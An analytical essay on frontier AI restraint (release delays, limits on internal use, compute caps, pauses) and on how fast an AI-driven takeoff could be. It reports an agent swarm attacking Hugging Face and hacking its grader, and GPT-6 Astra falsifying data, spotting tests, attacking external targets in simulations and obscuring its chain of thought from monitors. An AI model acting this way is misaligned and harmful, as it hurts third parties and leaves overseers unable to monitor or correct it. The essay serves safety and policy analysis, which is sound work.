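# Will frontier AI developers hold back near AGI, and how much could restraint achieve during a takeoff?

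## What would restraint consist of, and why does the speed of progress matter?

On 30 November 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower AI progress within hours of each other. Dario Amodei said Anthropic had postponed training its next model until at least January, and Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far machine intelligence should surpass human intelligence (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). The race continued, and *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, pointed out that Anthropic had released two new models only three weeks before Amodei's announcement.

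For a frontier AI developer, restraint means building, using or releasing a more capable model later than it could. The argument for restraint is that AI models have begun to do part of the research that produces the next models, so progress may speed up and the work of making those models safe may fall behind. But delay also postpones medicines that AI might help discover, and a less careful company or a hostile state may build the more capable model first.

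### Some terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of its time, as Anthropic and OpenAI both do. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. A single such system could draft a merger contract and design a drug trial. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) defines AGI more loosely, as a broad human or superhuman level of capability. Forecasters often prefer narrower milestones. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz distinguishes AI that can fully automate AI research from AI that can do every digital task.

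Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable successors, and it comes in degrees. At the mild end, models write code for human researchers, which they already do on a large scale. According to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in four years. At the far end, a model builds better versions of itself with no human guidance, which is what people usually mean by "full" recursive self-improvement.

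Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level at AI research to far beyond human ability. If a company's models matched its research staff in March and by December were running a research programme that none of the staff could follow, the takeoff would have lasted about nine months.

Alignment means making an AI system's behaviour and aims match what its developers and users intend. An alignment failure gave the calls for restraint in 2026 much of their force. According to Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets, though nobody had asked them to and the targets were unrelated to their task. The agents also tried to hack into the grader that was scoring them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei fears that a swarm with the same faults and another six to twelve months of capability gains could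 take over much of the internet.

A lead is the calendar time by which one developer or country is ahead of the next. According to Amodei, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Because leads are this short, he can call a six-week delay substantial.

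### Why speed matters

Making a model safe takes time, and the time available depends on how soon the next model arrives. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2025), who works at Anthropic but writes in his own name, gives a simple framework in which each developer needs to keep its capability frontier within its safety range. The capability frontier is the most powerful systems the developer has built or deployed so far, and the safety range is the most powerful systems it can build and deploy safely.

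Carlsmith names three "security factors" that determine whether this succeeds. Safety progress extends the range, for instance through better control over a model's motives or tighter limits on what it can access. Risk evaluation, which includes tests for dangerous capabilities, tracks where the frontier and the range lie and forecasts where the next step would land. Capability restraint is the ability to stop or change course when the next step would land outside the range.

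Carlsmith compares safety progress, risk evaluation and restraint to parts of an expedition into a dark cave with patches of toxic slime on the walls and floor. Safety progress is a heat-lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a weak flashlight that shows some of it, and restraint is the ability not to walk forward until the slime has gone. Even a good lamp is of little use if the expedition can't stop while it melts the slime.

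Carlsmith acknowledges that the model is crude. Capability has many dimensions, and safety is a matter of degree. People also disagree about where the safety range ends, and someone who thinks AI development is safe by default would set no limit and see no benefit in restraint.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer's frontier and its safety range start level and both advance one step every six months. If AI research assistants then halve the time each capability step takes, while safety work keeps its old pace, after a year the frontier will have moved four steps and the safety range two. The developer would have to pause capability work for another year to let safety catch up. At one capability step a month, a single year would open a gap of ten steps, or five years of safety work. The longer the acceleration lasts, the longer the developer would have to pause, and the more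 a rival could do in the meantime.

There is some evidence for this acceleration, though it covers only one company and one kind of task. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in autumn 2026. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the difference to help from AI, WPXI reported.

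Safety work can speed up too, because the models that speed up capability research can also do alignment research. In a later essay, Carlsmith puts much of his hope in this because human alignment researchers are too few and too slow. He adds that the amount of time the AIs get for this work still matters. Governments are harder to speed up, and Amodei compares the meeting of AI and politics to the hobbits' trouble with the slow-speaking Treebeard in *The Lord of the Rings*.

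### How deep the restraint goes

The shallowest form of restraint is to finish a model and not release it. Anthropic did this with its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei's later estimate that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting.

Yet holding back a release may not slow capability progress at all, because the developer's own staff can still use the new model to write code and run experiments for its successor. Research could even speed up if chips that would have served customers go to research instead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* therefore does not count longer testing before release as pacing. The delay does give testers more time with the model before the public has it. It might also slow followers more than the developer that chose it, because companies that learn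 from their competitors' newest public models would have less to learn from.

To slow its own research, a developer has to limit internal deployment, meaning its own use of its models. Anthropic has adopted a small version of this as an experiment. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Alignment and security work is exempt, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work qualifies. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.

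Researchers keep working during such a wait, with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran both rules through a takeoff model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delays it by 126. The delays are longer than a single wait, presumably because the rule applies to each new frontier model.

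Delaying a training run goes further, because the stronger model doesn't yet exist for anyone to use. Anthropic's postponement to January is an example. But its researchers keep their existing models and chips, and can apply whatever they discover in the meantime to the run when it starts. Some of the lost progress may then come back in one jump. This stored-up potential is usually called an overhang. Outsiders also have trouble verifying such a delay. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic ever saw the original November date.

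A developer could instead cut its research compute, the computing power used by experiments, AI researchers and training runs. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, illustrate this with a company that uses 64% of its computing power to make models more capable and 19% to serve customers. Their reallocation gives capability research 19% and customers 51%, and leaves more for safety research and for the classifiers that screen out misuse. The company could still train and sell models, but it would have less compute for every way of improving them. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on AI companies' capability research, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" (runaway progress driven by AI research) by a year. They doubt that a year is enough, and would use it to set up a more durable regime.

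The strongest form of restraint is to slow down or stop, knowing that others will pull ahead. A company that did this could still publish safety research, and would have more resources free to do it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI can be built safely.

This order reflects how much of a company's research each step affects. It is only a rough guide to the time gained, since a two-year ban on internal use would gain more time than a six-week delay to one training run.

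### Alone or together

A company can take any of these steps on its own, which Carlsmith calls individual restraint. This can take two forms. A developer that is ahead can burn its lead by spending the time on safety work instead of on staying in front. The time it gains is at most the length of its lead, which may be very short if everyone is racing hard. A developer can also drop out and accept that it will fall behind. It might do this because the risk looks too high, because it refuses to cause a catastrophe even if someone else would, or because it hopes others in its position will do the same. However, the developers that stay in the race will continue to create the danger.

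Collective restraint means that several developers slow down because of dealings with one another or with an outside authority. One form is an agreement between companies. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits that developers would promise not to cross until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. One of his proposed measures is perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a perplexity limit would be good but that other proposals are better, partly because developers could game the measure. OpenAI had already allowed for something similar in *our principles*, which foresees periods of working with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious problems before going further.

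Governments can also impose restraint by law or agree on it by treaty. Carlsmith is comparatively hopeful about domestic regulation, since states already require detailed safety cases (structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use) for nuclear power and commercial aviation. He is much less sure about restraint between countries. No body has the authority over states that a government has over companies, and he doubts that creating one would be wise, given how much power it would hold. Individual restraint largely avoids the danger of concentrating power in this way.

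### Pausing and pacing

A pause stops a specified activity completely for a time. In March 2023 an open letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. In October 2026 a group of academics proposed stopping the training of new frontier models for much longer, perhaps ten years. *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, a Nautilus article by two of the group, explains that chip makers would switch to chips that run existing models well but are impractical for training new ones.

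Pacing means deliberately slowing capability progress without stopping it, and Amodei says explicitly that it does not mean halting training. The phrase "pacing the frontier" came into wider use in the summer of 2026, when more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing by its result, as moderating when AIs above a given capability level appear in a given country or worldwide. By that definition, a pause is one tool for pacing, and in practice the two overlap. Anthropic, for example, stopped one activity for some weeks while the rest of its research continued.

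People's choice of word still tends to reflect how much time they think safety needs. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and thinks an extra year or two, if used well, could greatly reduce the risk. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks getting the risk very low would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible and governments to use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also finds Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, and says Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that good practice and moderate caution will be enough.

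Carlsmith supports restraint but is wary of the idea that researchers will solve the problem during a single pause and the race will then resume as before. He wants restraint to apply again at each new level of capability, with standards that a developer can meet and a way to decide whether it has met them.

### Two separate questions

The effect of restraint depends on whether developers will hold back when doing so means losing revenue or their place in the race, and on whether the pace of a takeoff leaves enough time for holding back to matter. These two questions are independent. A company that sincerely kept its safety promises and stopped training as soon as its models looked dangerous would gain only ten days of safety work if a rival were ten days behind, because it would then have to resume training or lose its lead. A company with a one-year lead could stop for eleven months and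 still be in front, yet start its next training run on schedule anyway.

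## How fast could AI progress become once AI does the research?

AI progress could accelerate through a feedback loop. A developer trains a model that can do some of its researchers' work, then runs many copies of it. The copies find better algorithms, cleaner data and faster code, which raise the developer's software efficiency, or how much capability it gets from each unit of computation. The same chips can then train a better model and run more copies of it, and those copies look for further improvements.

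Human researchers also raise software efficiency every year, but this doesn't create more human researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that if models reached expert level at AI research and cost about as much to run as today's, one frontier developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Frontier developers now employ thousands. Chan and Winter's co-authors include the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark.

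Better chips could also speed up progress, but the wait for them is long. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that a new data centre typically takes one to two years to build and a new cutting-edge chip factory four to five. Its best guess was that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the wait. A developer can start using a better model almost immediately, so a sudden acceleration would have to come mainly from software.

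### The growth law

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, with S for software efficiency, it comes to this:

growth rate of S = research effort / Sᵇ

The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b is 1, doubling the efficiency of software doubles the research effort needed to keep improving it at the same percentage rate. If b is 2, the effort needed quadruples. In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort.

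Once AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, research effort rises with software efficiency, S, say in proportion to Sᵃ. If a is 1, doubling S doubles the effort, for instance because twice as many AI researchers fit on the same chips. The exponent would be lower if the extra researchers duplicated each other's work, and higher if they were also better researchers.

The growth rate of S is then proportional to Sᵃ⁻ᵇ, so whether progress speeds up depends on the ratio r = a/b, known as the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because effort grows faster than difficulty. It slows if r is below 1 and keeps a constant pace if r is exactly 1.

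If a = 1 and the first doubling of S takes four months, each later doubling takes 2ᵇ⁻¹ times as long as the one before. At r = 2, b is 0.5, so each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 months | 5 days | 13 months |
| 1.2 | 3.6 months | 6 weeks | 25 months |
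| 1 | 4 months | 4 months | 40 months |
| 0.8 | 4.8 months | 19 months | 98 months |

At r = 1.2, a developer makes as much progress in about two years as it would in eight at r = 0.8. But the two cases look similar at the start, when the second doubling takes 3.6 months at r = 1.2 and 4.8 months at r = 0.8. A company could easily mistake one for the other while it still had plenty of time to slow down.

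The law is a simplification. At r = 2, it implies infinite efficiency before the end of the fourteenth month, but real software must have some limit, so r would have to fall eventually. The law also leaves out growth in computing power, the chips and data that research needs, any tasks that AI can't do, and the time that training takes. A frontier training run can last three months or more, which is hard to reconcile with a doubling every five days, although developers can also improve an existing model without starting again.

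Predicting what models could do after ten doublings also requires a separate estimate of how capability responds to efficiency, because a thousandfold gain in efficiency is not a thousandfold gain in ability.

### Estimates of r

Nobody has observed a fully automated AI company, so researchers infer r from years in which humans did most of the research. When software efficiency grows at a steady rate, effort must be growing just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty, which means that effort grows b times as fast as S. Dividing the growth rate of S by the growth rate of effort therefore gives 1/b, which equals r if a is 1.

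Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which puts r at 1, on the borderline. But the estimates of efficiency growth they review range from 1.5-fold a year, for the first phase of training in small models, to tenfold a year, for the whole development process. If effort tripled each year, r could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.1. The figure for effort is also uncertain, because companies don't publish how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers.

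Chan and colleagues report that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill found higher values of r, with central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. If r stayed at these levels and no other bottleneck appeared, Chan and colleagues calculate, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. In the worked example above, however, progress becomes ten times faster after 13 months at r = 1.9 and after 33 months at r = 1.2.

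Forethought, a research organisation, has published two papers on the question. In the first, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson judged from historical data that progress in AI software would not accelerate without an additional feedback loop, such as AI systems contributing to the research.

The second, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, estimates how far the acceleration could go by simulating many takeoffs with parameters drawn at random from ranges. To set the range for one parameter, the distance to the limits of software efficiency, the researchers interviewed various people about how far efficiency could rise beyond that of the human brain, then asked others to review the guesses. Critics called the range too narrow, and one of the researchers agreed that the complaint was fair. A wider range would put more probability on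 very dramatic explosions.

### How long a takeoff might last

Before these papers, in 2023, Davidson published a fuller model that tracks chips, spending and software together. Davidson defines takeoff as the time from AI that could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them, and guessed that the second needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by software efficiency.

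He put the probability of a takeoff lasting under three months at about 10%, under one year at 25%, under three years at 50% and under ten years at 80%. Takeoff is slower if measured from 20% to 100% automation of AI research instead, with a 10% chance that it lasts under one year and a 30% chance that it lasts under three. This is because he expected AI to automate AI research before the wider economy, so research would already be moving fast when automation of the economy reached 20%.

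Davidson warned that these probabilities weren't robust, and they shift a lot with his assumptions. Cutting his median estimate of the computation needed for AGI by a factor of 100,000 raised the chance of a takeoff in under a year from 25% to 40%. Much of the takeoff he describes happens before AI matches human researchers. His best guess was that getting from AGI to superintelligence would take less than a year, unless humanity chose to go slower.

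Other forecasters have made predictions about milestones along the way. In August 2025 METR published a pilot survey on whether growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. Experts gave this a median chance of 20% and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) 8%. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a policy think tank, cite a simple METR forecast in which AI has automated over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. But a date for automation doesn't settle how fast progress will be afterwards, because even complete automation would lead to a slowdown if r is 0.8.

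### Experiments need chips

The most serious objection to a software-driven takeoff is that testing ideas takes computing power, and AI researchers can't make more chips by writing software. In 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers and the same number of chips, each researcher could run only a thousandth as many experiments.

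In the growth law, this lowers a. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. As a rough illustration, suppose labour accounts for a third of research effort and experiments for two-thirds. Doubling the number of researchers alone would then raise effort by only about 26%. The exponent a would fall from 1 to a third, and even an r of 1.9 would drop to about 0.6. If more labour couldn't make up for missing experiments at all, extra researchers would eventually add nothing.

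One reply is that better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. When a developer halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, any experiment that trains such a model needs half as much too. But this helps only if researchers can keep learning from models of that ability. Chan and colleagues think the limited data available rule out a software-driven explosion if the compute needed for experiments grows in proportion to frontier training runs, but they don't know whether it does.

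Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms for the first phase of training improved about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale, which suggests that some of the best ideas pay off only on very large runs. Cunningham and colleagues give a formula for the extreme case, in which better algorithms don't help at all until the developer has enough chips to use them.

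However, researchers already predict the behaviour of large models from very small ones, and AI systems might learn to do this better. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that existing algorithms may work best at large scale because companies were scaling up when they developed them. A company with a fixed stock of chips would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well on the chips it has.

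Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace experiments, using changes in the relative prices of the two, but their results were inconclusive. A developer could measure this more directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. That would be expensive, so a developer could instead ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

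The AI Futures Model, which Gould and Bostock used to estimate waiting periods, already accounts for this objection. During takeoff, its measure of research effort gives almost all the weight to experiment compute. The model can still forecast superintelligence, so a heavy dependence on chips need not prevent a takeoff, though it does make limits on chips more effective at slowing one.

### Tasks that AI can't do

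Work that still needs people could also hold up research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of improvement that a single r combines. Efficiency gains provide more automated researchers, much as population growth provides more human ones. Capability gains let those researchers do a wider range of tasks. If either kind of gain falls too far behind, growth slows.

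The paper gives an upper bound for the second problem. Let L be the research capacity of the human staff working alone and α the share of tasks that AI can do. Even with unlimited AI labour, total capacity can't exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

Here σ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how easily extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another. If σ is 0, automating 90% of tasks makes research at most ten times as productive, because the staff can put all their time into the remaining tenth. Automating 99% allows a hundredfold gain. If σ is 0.5, automating 90% is enough for a hundredfold gain.

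The pace of a takeoff therefore depends heavily on the last few tasks to be automated. A takeoff might stay modest for years and then speed up sharply as AI takes over those tasks, or stall on one that is hard to automate. Work by Davidson and others, cited by Chan and colleagues, suggests that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could produce an explosion despite such bottlenecks. But there are no good data on which tasks will resist automation longest.

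Progress could also come in spurts. Cunningham and colleagues consider a model whose training needs two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses half of the computing, reducing one to zero only halves the total. Progress then stalls until AI can improve the other.

AI may likewise advance quickly only where a computer can quickly check the answer, as in programming and much of mathematics, and more slowly in work that depends on slow laboratory tests. This would give society longer to prepare for generally superhuman AI. It would help less with cybersecurity, where Chan and colleagues think AI could become superhuman early.

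### The measurements of 2026

Some feedback from AI to AI research clearly exists. Cunningham and Whitfill's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (METR, 2026) notes that some people call any such feedback recursive self-improvement, while others reserve the term for growth that is fully autonomous or faster than exponential. People can therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun. The growth law instead describes how strong the feedback is.

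METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of the trend. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Fist and Khan give a doubling time of seven months, which matches the long-run trend since 2019. But METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and later estimates by other groups put it at about four months.

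A strengthening loop would make the doubling time shrink, but so would bigger budgets or a new training method. METR's current tasks also can't reliably show whether progress has accelerated since the spring, because METR considers values above 16 hours on them unreliable and Anthropic's Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours by then.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index tries to measure how much of the company's AI research and development is automated, using a six-level scale developed by Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages. Claude "led" under 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that "leading" means Claude can complete most of a task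 from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude did at least large chunks under close direction. It was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

The rise is steep, but the index is a prototype. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky. The index also measures the share of work Claude leads, not how much faster research goes. If the other 74% took people as long as before, and doing more of the work Claude leads couldn't substitute for it, handing over 26% would raise output by at most about 35%. The true gain could be larger because Claude also helps with most of the other 74%.

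Direct evidence on speed is mixed. Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. METR's estimate that the company had roughly doubled its pace covers only well-specified tasks.

OpenAI's researchers took up AI agents quickly, according to the company's figures. In a company chart that Willison (2026) reproduces on his blog, the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the steepest part began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also reported in July that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. These figures suggest that researchers find the agents valuable, but they don't measure how many more discoveries the researchers make.

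AI models' results are more uneven on tests of actual research. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging. In a sceptical post of September 2026, the writer Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as showing little or no improvement.

METR ran a harder test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contributors had already made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR gave six AI models a highly optimised record to improve and let each spend up to $10,000 on computing. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the models' contributions so far as small. People needed roughly 16 hours of work to gain each further 1% of speed, and spent most of that time on ideas that failed. The test covers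 one small model that people had already improved many times, so it may understate what AI can do in areas that fewer people have worked on.

Cunningham and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to judge from such evidence whether the loop can sustain its own acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. On their assumptions, the loop sustains its acceleration if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive to meet that threshold.

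To see how close developers are to the threshold of 15% per point, they look at the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which corresponds to an r of about 0.6 in the growth law. To reach the threshold, AI would have had to make research roughly nine times as productive over the same period.

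Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, since it rests on staff self-reports. Technical workers in METR's survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Research as a whole also speeds up less than the tasks AI helps with, because labour is only one input to research.

However, the 9% is an average over a period in which AI went from barely useful to doing much of the work. If all of the gain came in the last eight points, the recent return would be about 19% per point, which is above the threshold. If the true gain was also only twofold, the recent return would be about 9%, which is below it. So the same data could support a return above or below the threshold, depending on how much one trusts the staff's estimates and when one thinks the gains arrived.

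Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but is probably getting stronger. Chan and colleagues read their result the same way and expect the gap to keep narrowing. In METR's note, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

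## Why might a takeoff be hard to slow once it has begun?

If AI research did begin to accelerate for long, people who wanted to slow it down might find that they had left it too late. The argument for this worry has six premises:

1. Companies and governments take about as long as ever to make decisions, while AI capability doubles in less and less time.
2. Warning signs come late or are hard to read.
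3. The decisive progress happens in internal deployment, where outsiders can't see it.
4. The reward for carrying on grows as the prize comes nearer.
5. Companies, customers and governments come to depend on the systems.
6. Methods and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) spread, so stopping one project doesn't remove the capability.

Each premise describes a separate obstacle, and some are much stronger than others.

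### Decision time and doubling time

Suppose a government needs six months to agree on a limit and bring it into force, and the best model can handle 16-hour tasks when the debate opens. If the length of task that the best model can handle doubles every four months, it would reach about 45 hours by the time the limit takes effect. If it doubles every month, it would reach about 1,000 hours, or half a working year.

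In an accelerating takeoff, a delay of the same length also allows more progress the later it starts. Under the growth law with r = 2 and a first doubling of four months, software efficiency rises about threefold during a six-month decision that begins with the takeoff, and about 21-fold during one that begins six months later.

New laws often take longer than six months. Amodei writes that Congress can take several years to act, and he worries that even the policy moves that followed Mythos are at least a year behind the technology. Three years at a steady four-month doubling time is nine doublings, or a 512-fold increase, so slow legislation would be a problem even if progress never sped up.

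METR's review of Anthropic suggests that progress has sped up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that scores on the company's own capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If that is right, about as much progress now happens during a decision that takes six months as used to happen during one that took a year. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. It concluded, with little confidence, that no major bottleneck would block further progress over the next 12 months. It also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent acceleration look larger.

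Sceptics doubt that doubling times will keep falling. Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that no explosion is under way. According to the summary in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, he expects each gain in capability to speed up research by less than the one before, and further acceleration to take exponentially more computing power and money. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas likewise found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last. If the doubling time levels off, AI will advance by about the same factor during any six-month decision, and a government can allow for that by writing rules for the models it expects in six months' time.

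Companies and governments can also shorten the time they need to decide. A chief executive can stop a training run in a day, and a legislature can pass a law in advance that takes effect when a model reaches some threshold. An agreement between countries is much harder to speed up. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, worries that if companies promise to pause only once things become dangerous, the pause will take people by surprise and leave too little time to coordinate internationally. A threshold set in advance works only if someone can tell when a model has crossed it.

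### Reading the warning signs

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how hard a takeoff can be to slow. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, an outside group that spent three days testing the model for deception and sabotage. In one test, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

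Although that looks like a large improvement, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because the testing period was short and Astra's written reasoning often showed awareness of being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested. Astra showed this awareness in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the high setting.

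The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, did find misbehaviour when it gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip harmful code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. But Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and AISI couldn't yet tell how much this affected its actions. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly believes are simulated, the result is much weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world. AISI also tested whether Astra would sabotage AI safety research unprompted, and found no cases.

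Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, says the testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe. That claim goes further than the system card, in which Apollo described the limits of its own brief test and AISI reported some clear findings alongside its doubts.

Developers can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it answers. OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought is shorter than Sol's and leaves out more of the evidence a monitor would need. Astra can also control what it writes there. When chains of thought were about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) long, Astra followed instructions about how to write them 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. When OpenAI told it not to reason about a trivia question, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the right answer.

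OpenAI's best reply is a test on more ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's records and simulated how each model would have continued them. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in only 9.6% of the tasks. When OpenAI left out every task where either model's reasoning mentioned it, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is real evidence that Astra behaves better. But OpenAI could leave out only the tasks where a model wrote down that it was being tested, and Astra writes down less.

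Monitors that see a model's actions as well as its reasoning also do much better. When OpenAI told Astra to carry out sabotage and hide it, a specialised monitor with the full record caught nearly every attempt. But the monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice sometimes failed to rate the sabotage as urgent enough to page the security team. OpenAI warns that if future models' reasoning loses as much readability as Astra's did, it will soon be much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

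Warnings about the speed of research can be just as ambiguous. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in a public report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. In a private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

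METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months later. That is enough time for about one doubling at today's rate, or nearly four at a rate of one a month.

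Close observers can miss an acceleration too. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Measurement may also be getting worse when it matters more. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

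Some warnings are clear, though. The swarm that attacked Hugging Face had obviously gone wrong, and Westover thinks this and other security failures already show that developing AI at full speed isn't safe. Ambiguous evidence is mainly a problem for a policy that waits for proof of danger. It would instead lead to delay under a rule that limits the pace by default and relaxes when a developer shows that its models are safe.

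### Progress behind closed doors

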